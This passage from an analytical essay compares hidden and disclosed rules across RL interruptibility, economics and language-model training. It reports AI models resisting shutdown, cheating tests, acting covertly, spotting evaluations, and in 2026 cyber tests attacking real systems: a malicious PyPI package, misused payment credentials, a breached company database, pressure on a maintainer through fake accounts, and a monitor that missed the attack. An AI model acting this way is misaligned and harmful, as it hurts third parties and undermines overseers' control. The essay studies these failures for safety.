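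A designer can in principle have both by recording the executed action when the supervisor overrides the agent and the requested action when damage changes what the agent does. This requires knowing in advance whether a change comes from an override or from damage.

### From tables of values to neural networks

The convergence proofs cover programs that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says safe interruptibility is guaranteed only for certain algorithms and only in the limit, so it is not a general property of deployed agents.

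A common engineering choice can make even Q-learning take overrides into account. Many programs speed up learning by adding up the rewards from several real steps before they switch to a forecast. Leike and colleagues used a single step for Rainbow because, with three, the total included some of the staggering and Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

Large language models usually learn through policy-gradient methods, which are further from Q-learning. A policy-gradient method that records its own requests follows the slope of the return it actually earns. If the supervisor reacts only to the current request, that return already includes the effect of the overrides, so the method should adapt to them much as direct reward maximization does. If the supervisor inspects the whole policy, the usual estimate of the slope leaves out how the supervisor's reaction would change with the policy,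 so the method adapts only partly. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

The available experiments give little reason for optimism about policy-gradient methods. A2C, which combines a policy gradient with a value estimate, learned to press the button in the original off-switch task. Langlois and Everitt compared REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with Q-learning and an evolution strategy. Each learner chose between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a supervisor who favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to ask mostly for the worst action and earned 0.55. Q-learning ignored the supervisor and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE did worst, at −0.54, which is below what random choice would earn. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

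In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tested actor-critic agents on a larger off-switch board with two sources of shutdown signals, one authorized and one not. The agent was supposed to disable the unauthorized source and accept signals from the authorized one. Standard agents almost never did both. Extra rewards for accepting signals didn't fix the problem, and neither did forcing the agent to accept them, since it could still stop the signals from arriving.

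Hudson's solution changes the agent's goal and leaves it fully informed. The agent can refuse a shutdown without penalty, and its reward for any action is the return it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In the corridor example, going straight is worth 10 with refusal and the detour is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting the supervisor's decision earns 10.1, while the detour earns at most 8.1. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere with the supervisor, even though it knows about the supervisor. On the larger board, this method produced the intended behaviour at a high rate, and prompting language models with a goal of this form greatly reduced their attempts to avoid shutdown. The evidence is limited to small boards and prompts, but it suggests that an agent can know about an override without learning to resist it.

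Not knowing about an override can itself be dangerous for an agent with a memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train simulated drones to cross an area containing ten other aircraft. The drones saw these aircraft only intermittently, so their networks had to remember the aircraft's positions. A supervisor occasionally took over the steering for up to two seconds. All the drones trained with these takeovers and could observe the turns they had actually made. Some also received their own last steering request and a signal that the supervisor had replaced it.

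Conrad and colleagues tested each drone in pairs of flights with the same starting conditions, one with a takeover and one without. In 15% of the pairs, the uninformed drone collided after the supervisor handed back control but did not collide in the uninterrupted flight. The informed drones did so in 4 to 6% of pairs, depending on the network design. Flights without interruptions went at least as well as before. The informed drones also processed their inputs differently, so the signal may not account for all of the reduction in collisions.

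Like windup, the fault appears after control returns and worsens with the length of the takeover. In 48% of the pairs, the flight with one 20-step interruption failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded. With four 5-step interruptions, the figure was about 30%. To isolate the role of memory, Conrad and colleagues copied an interrupted drone's memory into an uninterrupted one mid-flight, and collisions rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory at the handover made things worse, because it also erased the drone's record of where the other aircraft were.

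Their training method left the overridden steps out of the policy's update, so the policy got no credit or blame for turns it had not chosen. The value estimate still learned from those steps, and it affects how the algorithm judges the actions that came before the takeover. As with empirical Sarsa, a drone trained this way could therefore learn to avoid situations where overrides would reduce its reward. However, the takeovers in training came at random times, so the drones could not avoid them, and the experiment could not test whether they would learn to.

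## People who face secret exams, patrols and scoring rules

Police forces and examiners make their checks unpredictable because people who know where the patrol is or what the exam covers will adapt to it. Banks keep their credit formulas secret for a similar reason. Unlike a pilot who reaches an unseen limit in mid-manoeuvre, these people can plan ahead, so their response to a hidden rule depends on what they believe about it.

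### One patrol and ten roads

Suppose ten roads share one police patrol, and a driver gains 20 from speeding on any of them. The driver knows the fine and that there is only one patrol. The police choose whether to reveal where the patrol is.

If they announce the road, the driver slows down there, as long as the fine is more than 20, and speeds on the other nine. If they hide it and it is equally likely to be on any road, speeding costs a tenth of the fine on average, whichever road the driver takes. With $n$ roads, $m$ patrols, a gain $g$ and a fine $F$:

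$$\text{announced: } m \text{ roads secured if } F > g \qquad\qquad \text{hidden: all } n \text{ roads secured if } \frac{m}{n}F > g$$

Hiding the patrol therefore works once the fine exceeds $ng/m$, which here is $10 \times 20 / 1 = 200$.

| Fine | Average cost of speeding, patrol hidden | Roads secured, hidden | Roads secured, announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
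| 300 | 30 | 10 | 1 |

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies this reasoning to school exams. Suppose an exam covers one topic out of ten, and knowing that topic is worth 100 units of effort to a student. If the topic is secret, learning any one of the ten has an expected value of 10. A strong student, who needs 5 units of effort per topic, will learn all ten, while a weak student, who needs 20, will learn none. If the topic is announced, both students will learn only that topic. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult.

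The police can also disclose part of their plan. If the fine is 100 and they announce that the patrol will be on one of four named roads, speeding on any of those roads costs 25 on average. This deters speeding on all four, while full disclosure deters it on one road and full secrecy on none. Police can also concentrate enforcement in time. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show that occasional bursts of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime, and they report support for several of the theory's implications.

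The sharp threshold depends on all drivers being alike. If their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the average is still 20, but a hidden patrol with a fine of 100 now deters the quarter of drivers who gain less than 10. Across ten roads, that equals all the drivers on two and a half roads. Hiding the patrol therefore deters more drivers than announcing it, even though the same fine deterred no one when the patrol was hidden and all drivers were alike.

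### Uncertain weights on several tasks

Secrecy can also change how people divide their effort. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study everything if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when secrecy has this effect and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

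In their model, an employer wants balanced effort on two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which. If $e_1$ is effort on the easier task and $e_2$ is effort on the harder one, the worker's cost of effort is $\tfrac12(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2$, where $\lambda$ is above 1. An employer who pays the same published rate for both tasks gets effort only on the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would fix this if the employer knew which task that was. If workers can choose among published contracts, they are tempted to pick the one that pays extra for the task they already find easy. Ederer and colleagues proved that no such menu of contracts, with pay proportional to measured performance, gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

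The opaque alternative is a coin toss after the work is done. One task earns the full rate $\beta$ per unit and the other earns only $k\beta$, with $k$ below 1. A worker who has neglected the harder task is badly off if the coin favours it, and a risk-averse worker values extra money most when badly off. Some effort on the harder task therefore serves as insurance. When the worker does both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is

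$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}$$

where $r$ measures risk aversion. For a harder task that costs 25% more ($\lambda = 1.25$), with $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, the model gives these efforts:

| Risk aversion $r$ | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

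Under a secret scoring rule, a worker who doesn't mind risk behaves exactly as if the employer had published a rate of 0.5 for each task. For a slightly risk-averse worker, secrecy adds risk without leading them to balance effort across the tasks.

Even when the coin toss balances effort, the employer has to pay the worker for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues proved that a published scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds harder, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference between the tasks. The opaque scheme is better when balance matters enough and the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very risk-averse and performance is measured with little noise.

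All of this assumes simple pay formulas. If the employer could publish a formula of any complexity, there would be one that gave the worker the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost. The employer is using opacity in place of a complicated rule that few people would understand.

### The price of opacity

Unlike the police, banks need some people to respond to the rule correctly. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50, and any applicant can add up to 10 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 60, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 will raise their scores to 60, nobody below 50 can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes.

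If the bank keeps the same bar secret, applicants have to guess it:

| Guess | What applicants do | Qualified applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those from 50 to 60 raise their scores to 60 | None |
| 58 | Those from 48 to 58 raise their scores to 58, and those above 58 do nothing | Everyone from 50 to 60 |
| 63 | Those from 53 to 63 raise their scores to 63, and those below 53 give up | Everyone from 50 to 53 |

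If applicants guess that the cutoff for a loan is 58 when it is 60, they are wrong only about scores between 58 and 60, but everyone who scores from 50 to 60 misses out on a loan. This happens because people who adapt to a rule end up right at its edge, where a small error matters most.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. If $f$ is the bank's rule, $\hat f$ is the applicants' guess, and $\text{err}(f, \hat f)$ is the share of applicants the bank misjudges after they have adapted to the guess, then

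$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the loss is 10 percentage points for a guess of 58 and 3 for a guess of 63.

They also proved that secrecy must make the bank less accurate if enough people get a different result when they respond to the guess instead of the rule. It is enough for their share of the population to be more than twice the bank's error rate under disclosure, because secrecy can correct at most the mistakes the bank was already making, and every other changed result is a new mistake.

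In a simulation with a single score, each applicant guessed the bar from a sample of other people's scores and results. The loss from hiding the bar was about 50 percentage points when applicants had only a few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points once they had around 100 examples, although their guesses were already very accurate with 30 examples. The worked example suggests that the loss persists because an applicant who aims even slightly too low still fails.

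Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as their available credit. Hiding the scoring rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples of its decisions, and by about 4 when they had 4,096. With few examples, the lender turned down roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if it had disclosed the rule. Applicants with few contacts on the site's social network saw fewer examples. One of them would have got a loan without changing anything, but had seen mostly refusals, changed their features in response and lost the loan.

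The loan data are real, but the applicants' responses are simulated, and the lender chose its rule assuming that applicants knew it. A bank that knew everyone would guess 58 could lower its bar to 58 and misjudge only those between 48 and 50. So part of the extra error from secrecy arises because the bank doesn't know how people will respond. Secrecy can even reduce error, as it did in another of the paper's simulations, when applicants' wrong guesses happen to cancel the bank's mistakes.

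### Publishing part of a rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies partial disclosure, where the decision-maker can publish a list of possible rules that must include the real one. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and people will raise their score by up to 1 to be accepted. The best bar to publish is 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above then raises their score to 2, so the decision-maker is right about only 55% of people.

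Now suppose people know only that the bar is either 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is 90% likely. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 units of effort and adds only 0.1 to the chance of acceptance, so most people stop at 1.8 and fail. Those who start at 1.9 or above need at most 0.1 units to reach 2, so they make the effort. The decision-maker is now right about everyone. This works only because people are 90% confident in the wrong bar, so it should stop working once they have seen enough people fail at 1.8.

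Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that people make an effort only if it guarantees success under every rule on a published list, so the model doesn't require any particular belief about which rule will be used. A firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at both need no extra preparation, while those who are good at one may find that learning the other takes too much effort. On artificial data, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one published rule to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three, but it usually peaked at an intermediate amount of ambiguity. In another simulation, as the list grew, the effort qualified people needed to guarantee a pass fell at first and then rose moderately.

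An inaccurate hint can harm people who take it literally. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models people who receive the weights of a scoring formula with random errors added. Those who trust the hint fully put effort into features that hardly count, and people who can change their features easily waste more because they make bigger changes. In the paper's example, an accurate hint gives the group that changes easily an average benefit of 0.375 and the other group 0.167. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the group that changes easily loses 0.375 and the other group only 0.125. People who allow for errors in the hint avoid losses that would otherwise grow without limit as the errors grow. The gap between the groups is then often smallest when the hint is moderately accurate.

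### Evidence from schools, hospitals and credit scores

Field evidence clearly shows that people game published rules. Ederer and colleagues cite law schools that cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores, which counted toward a well-known ranking. They also cite work by Dranove and co-authors, which found that American hospital report cards led some doctors and hospitals to avoid very sick patients and may have left patients worse off. The report cards are weaker evidence for secrecy than they appear, because they introduced a public score as well as a known formula. A fair test would compare the same score with its formula published and hidden.

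People also try to uncover hidden rules. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that aimed to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring company. Exam secrecy gives people a reason to steal the questions. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that stronger incentives for high test scores may make unscrupulous teachers more likely to cheat, including by obtaining exams before the test date. This resembles the search for substitutes described at the start, since a teacher who cannot teach to a known test looks for another way to raise scores. But the incentive here came from the stakes, and the finding doesn't show how much secrecy contributed to the cheating.

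A laboratory experiment by Abeler and Jäger, also cited by Ederer and colleagues, more closely isolates the effect of how well people understand a rule. People did real tasks for pay, and their effort varied more and was further from the most profitable level under complex pay schemes than under simple ones. A published rule can therefore be partly hidden if people cannot work out what it rewards. However, the result concerns mistakes and does not show that people push harder against rules they don't understand.

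### Learners with millions of trials

Most of these arguments for secrecy assume that people have little experience of the rule. A person may apply for only a few mortgages in a lifetime, while a program in training can test a rule millions of times. If a hidden passing score lies between 0 and 100 and each attempt returns a pass or a fail, a learner can locate it to within a tenth of a point in ten attempts by halving the remaining range each time. Similarly, if a patrol always stays on the same one of the ten roads, a driver can find it by trying them all.

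People can make up for having few attempts by sharing what they learn. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared hiding one fixed rule with choosing at random between published rules for each decision. The hidden rule could do better while people acted alone, but not once they pooled a few observations. Choosing at random kept its benefit even then, because past decisions don't reveal which rule will come next.

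Choosing between two rules at random deters people who could satisfy either rule but not both. If the rules are equally likely, satisfying one brings the benefit only half the time, which may no longer be worth the effort. In one simulated example, randomizing cut the error rate from 43% to 34%.

An enforcer could instead keep changing the rule, but this can backfire if people respond to old versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who is still learning a good rule while people know only the past ones. If the current rule were public, people who could not pass it would leave their features alone, but when it is hidden, they may change their features and still fail. The decision-maker then can't tell what their original features were. If each older rule has 90% of the influence of the one after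 it, hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly ten.

Other assumptions fail for ordinary reinforcement learning. It maximizes average return and has no aversion to risk, so a coin toss between two tasks would leave it working only on the easier one, as in the first row of the effort table. It also does not assume the worst about rules it has not met, and the ambiguous interview depends on that assumption. The price of opacity should probably shrink too, because a program that falls just short of the bar can try again slightly higher, while the simulated loan applicants made one attempt based on other people's results. But retrying helps only if different requests produce different outcomes, which clipping can prevent.

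Random enforcement can fail at first to deter a learner that relies on experience alone. If speeding gains 20 per trip but carries a one-in-ten chance of a 300 fine, it loses 10 per trip on average, so a driver who knows the odds slows down. A program that does not know them has a 35% chance of never meeting the patrol in its first ten trips, in which case all its experience favours speeding. After 100 trips that chance is about 0.003%. Telling the learner the fine and the odds, while keeping the patrol's location secret, would let it learn that speeding loses on average without having to speed first, provided it can use the information.

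## Language models shown their rules, and language models left to infer them

Developers can give a language model a rule in words or leave it to infer the rule from rewards, and they have tried both. But security tests in 2026 showed that a model can correctly repeat the relevant information when asked and still act against it.

### Grading under an unseen rule, or teaching the rule

Suppose a developer wants a model to help people locked out of their homes, but not burglars, and writes a two-page policy on the subject. If only the graders, who may be people or other models, are given the policy, then the policy is a hidden constraint that the model in training has to infer from the scores its answers get.

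The same score can fit several rules. If a model gets a low score for explaining how to pick a neighbour's lock, the rule could be about neighbours, locks or burglary. A model that infers a rule about locks will also refuse to help a homeowner pick their own. A model that places the boundary slightly wrong will make most of its mistakes in borderline cases, which is also where hidden rules harmed the loan applicants.

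The developer can instead put the policy, with or without its reasons, into the text the model learns from. This is full disclosure, like the notice in the delivery driver's cab. Scoring is still necessary, because a model that has learned the policy can still get more reward by breaking it.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy itself. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method has four steps:

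1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. A reasoning model receives requests together with the relevant policy text, reasons about the policy in writing, and answers. A grader that also has the policy filters out the poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the requests and trains the helpful model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers. The policy is no longer in front of the model, so it has to learn to recall it.
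4. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, with scores from a grader that has the policy.

The last step resembles ordinary training under a grader, except that the learner has already studied the grader's rule.

Earlier methods also started from written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against a list of principles. But developers used the rules only to produce scores or labels, and OpenAI argues that this forced models to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples".

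In one published example, a user sends a coded request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that had learned only from examples of refusals might have missed the request, because coded text doesn't look like those examples.

The first model trained this way, o1, gave fewer harmful answers than its predecessor GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging, because a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests too. However, o1 also reasons at length before answering, unlike GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy text.

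### Covert actions before and after training

In 2025 OpenAI applied the method to deception, working with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, a model might claim to have finished a job it had abandoned.

The researchers wrote a short set of rules for the models to study. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. The rules also disallow excuses such as the greater good.

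| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Researchers who had not built the training tasks designed the tests of covert actions, which covered more than 180 situations, so the models had learned something that carried over to new situations. The conversations used a different measurement method, so the sizes of the two reductions are not directly comparable, but a deception rate of 14% is still high.

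We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the written rules and how much from the additional training. A second copy of o3, trained on the same tasks with the same scores but without the text, might also have improved. The difference between the two copies would be the effect of showing the model the rules.

The models also became better at recognizing tests during the anti-deception training, which could explain part of the improvement. Suppose a model acts covertly in 14% of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does. If it goes from recognizing 10% of tests to recognizing 97%, its average rate of covert action falls from about 13% to 0.4%, even though it behaves no better when it thinks the situation is real. Covert actions became more common when OpenAI removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and less common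 when it added such remarks. Test recognition also increases during ordinary reinforcement learning.

All of this depends on the visible reasoning being an accurate record, but penalizing misconduct in that reasoning can teach a model to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it.

### Giving reasons as well as rules

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains what the company wants Claude to consider when making decisions. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but explains these too, because Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it. One argument for this approach is that Claude is capable enough to use judgement, like an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. Another is that explanations help in situations that no rule anticipated. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Fortune* said that models "need to understand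 why we want them to behave in certain ways" (Nolan, 2026).

The argument about unanticipated situations seems right in principle, since gaps in a list of prohibitions make the nearest unblocked strategy possible. Suppose a model is given the rule "attack only the practice network" and the reason for it, that other networks belong to people who haven't agreed to an attack. The model can then work out that a company with the same name as the practice target is off limits. But it has to work this out itself, in the middle of a task that it could complete by wrongly concluding that the company is a permitted target. Anthropic's reasons explain why it chose this approach, but they are not evidence that the approach works.

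### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Sometimes developers give a model a rule that training doesn't enforce, and score the model by a different rule that it isn't shown. For example, they might ask for a program that solves a problem but give full marks to any program that passes one visible test. A program that just prints the expected answer then scores as well as a real solution.

The obvious fix is to improve the test, but that can be expensive. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the instruction instead. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, to imitate solutions that all used this cheat. In the inoculated version, each training request included an instruction to write code that would work only on the visible test. They then tested the model on requests without that instruction.

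The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions with ordinary requests. With two of the four instructions tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. It probably learned from those examples how to follow instructions and write valid code, without picking up the habit of cheating.

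A simplified model shows how this could happen. Let $b$ be the general tendency to cheat and $w$ the additional tendency when the instruction is present:

$$P(\text{cheat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b+w)}}$$

Each cheating example raises $b$ in proportion to $1 - P(\text{cheat})$, the probability that the model would not have cheated. If the instruction is present, $w$ rises by the same amount. Suppose $b$ starts at −3, so the model cheats on 5% of ordinary requests, and training runs for 100 updates with a step size of 0.1.

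| Instruction during training | Cheating with that instruction, before training | Cheating on ordinary requests, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 84% |
| An unrelated one ($w = 0$) | 5% | 46% |
| A weak request to cheat ($w = 1$) | 12% | 35% |
| A strong request to cheat ($w = 5$) | 88% | 9% |

The model already cheats most of the time when given the strong request, so it learns little more from the examples, and half of what it does learn appears only with the instruction.

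The experiments mostly fit this account. Wichers and colleagues also trained models in three other bad behaviours: rating restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambience, agreeing with users who got a sum wrong, and writing toxic replies on Reddit. In general, the more strongly an instruction drew out the bad behaviour before training, the better it prevented the model from learning that behaviour, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Unrelated instructions worked much less well. Qwen-2-7B is an exception. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they still worked, so the simplified model can't be the whole explanation.

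Inoculation is a form of disclosure because the altered instruction describes what the training accepts. Wichers and colleagues similarly describe it as bringing the instructions into line with the scoring. It reveals a permission to the learner, whereas the other disclosures in this subject reveal a limit. If the delivery company tells its drivers to keep to 50 km/h but rewards everyone who ignores this, the drivers learn to speed, and perhaps also that the company's rules can be ignored. If the company instead announces that it is suspending the limit for the week, they may speed just as much that week without learning anything about other weeks.

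Without such a disclosure, misconduct learned in one task can spread to unrelated ones. Models trained to write insecure code can begin to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to deceive and to sabotage work elsewhere. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, although the model still cheated on the programming tasks.

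### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change how well it works. In the arithmetic task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later tendency to agree with wrong answers. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. For the Reddit replies, asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" response worked better than asking for a harassing one, and asking for a response that would trigger a moderation system did not work at all. A developer therefore can't assume that every truthful description of the training will work.

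The bad behaviour can also still be triggered. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and found that they still gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the original phrase, or a close paraphrase, can reactivate the behaviour. It tries to fix this with further training, in which the model sees the phrase again but learns to answer as it would without it.

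So the model learns that something is allowed, but not exactly where the permission ends. Programs trained with a mask had the opposite problem, since they behaved well only while the mask was in place.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

All the methods so far change what a model learns in training. In the summer of 2026, two sets of incidents let researchers study what happens when a trained model gets new information during a task.

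In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents from its security testing. In each, a Claude model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a secret, an exercise known as capture the flag. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because the network was misconfigured. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

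Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted a record. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost contact with their targets and broke into nearby systems belonging to other organisations.

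The other set of incidents came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* says the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to press the volunteer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real harm resulted.

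AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to manipulate people. The testers therefore expected the model to infer this limit.

### Facts about the target, and prohibitions

The models may not have known their victims were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack on the software project without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 statements to it, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue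 for up to 50 turns, while another program invented realistic responses to its commands. In separate copies of the run, they stopped the model and asked it about the situation.

Once about four statements had been added to its summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 statements in the summary, it carried on with the attack in every run.

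A prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That rate is still worrying given how plain the instruction was, though in practice one like it would more often come from the user or developer than from the model's own summary.

Anthropic found a similar pattern with Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company. The model assumed that it had permission, because it could reach the company's site from the practice network and the name matched. Anthropic replayed the attack with different additions:

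| Addition to the replay | Share of runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the banner, almost all the remaining actions only read data. When asked whether it had authorization, Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75% of cases. But when asked who had granted that authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not have permission.

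So a fact that should have stopped the attack had little effect, while a prohibition had a large one. The prohibition stated a conclusion that the models otherwise had to draw from the fact themselves, and both had an unfinished task that depended on not drawing it.

In replays of the PyPI incident, hints that the network was real raised how often Mythos 5 noted this possibility at one key point from about 11% to 88%, but didn't change how often it went ahead with the upload. When Anthropic added a line stating that the server was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original upload. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. Stating a fact can therefore be enough to change the model's behavior if the fact is unambiguous and arrives at the right moment. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest command output, while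 the AISI statements were in a summary of earlier work, which may be why 16 of them had less effect than Anthropic's one.

Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for three of the models. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have stopped partly because it suspected a test.

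### How long a reminder lasts

Anthropic also measured how quickly an instruction loses its effect. In the PyPI replays, it added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did.

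This looks a little like windup. The model rereads the record of its own actions at every turn, so that record could act like the carriage's integral and push the model to continue. But an instruction might also lose influence with distance, regardless of what follows it. The intervening turns also show an attack continuing, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their text. Replacing those turns with the same amount of harmless work would help separate these explanations.

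Mythos 5's answers drifted in the same way. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems about 88% of the time when asked. By its 250th action, this had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The figure rose again to about 40% after a summary replaced the model's history for the second time, as if part of the accumulated record had gone. The first summary had no such effect, so clearing the history is not a reliable fix.

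Much of the decline came while websites were rejecting the model's attempts to register an account. This timing would fit windup, but to test for windup, researchers would have to compare this run with one in which registration worked immediately.

A fall in performance would not be enough to show windup either. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, but the company did not find the exact cause, so this case cannot be counted as windup.

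Mythos 5 had the evidence it needed to correct itself. Anthropic showed the results of its commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Otherwise it described the results as part of the simulation or didn't address whether the system was real. When security companies' scanners installed its package, for example, it treated them as actors in the exercise.

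Testers had caused part of this by giving Mythos 5 a false description of the network, which was like the carriage controller's outdated model of its motor. Mythos 5 also had the equivalent of a sensor, because its results came from the real internet, but it interpreted those results to fit the description, which a PI controller cannot do. Accurate feedback is therefore useful to a language model only if the model interprets it correctly.

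This also affects oversight. Anthropic ran the transcripts through a monitor that checks models' reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

### Blocked routes and permitted exits

The PyPI incident clearly shows two proposed signs of pressure: repeated refused requests and a move to near substitutes. To upload its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. It tried many email providers. When they required a phone number, it looked for one, and to pay for it, tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. Finally, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It took well over a thousand actions between deciding to upload the package and publishing it.

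None of these refusals gave the model a reason to think its plan was forbidden. A rejected email address looks much the same whether the site blocked it as a safeguard or has a technical fault. The model's persistence also doesn't require any build-up, because a model that keeps looking for a way to finish its task would persist too.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that models differ in what stops them from trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a named target and a history of failed attempts, and recorded how often the models tried.

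| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
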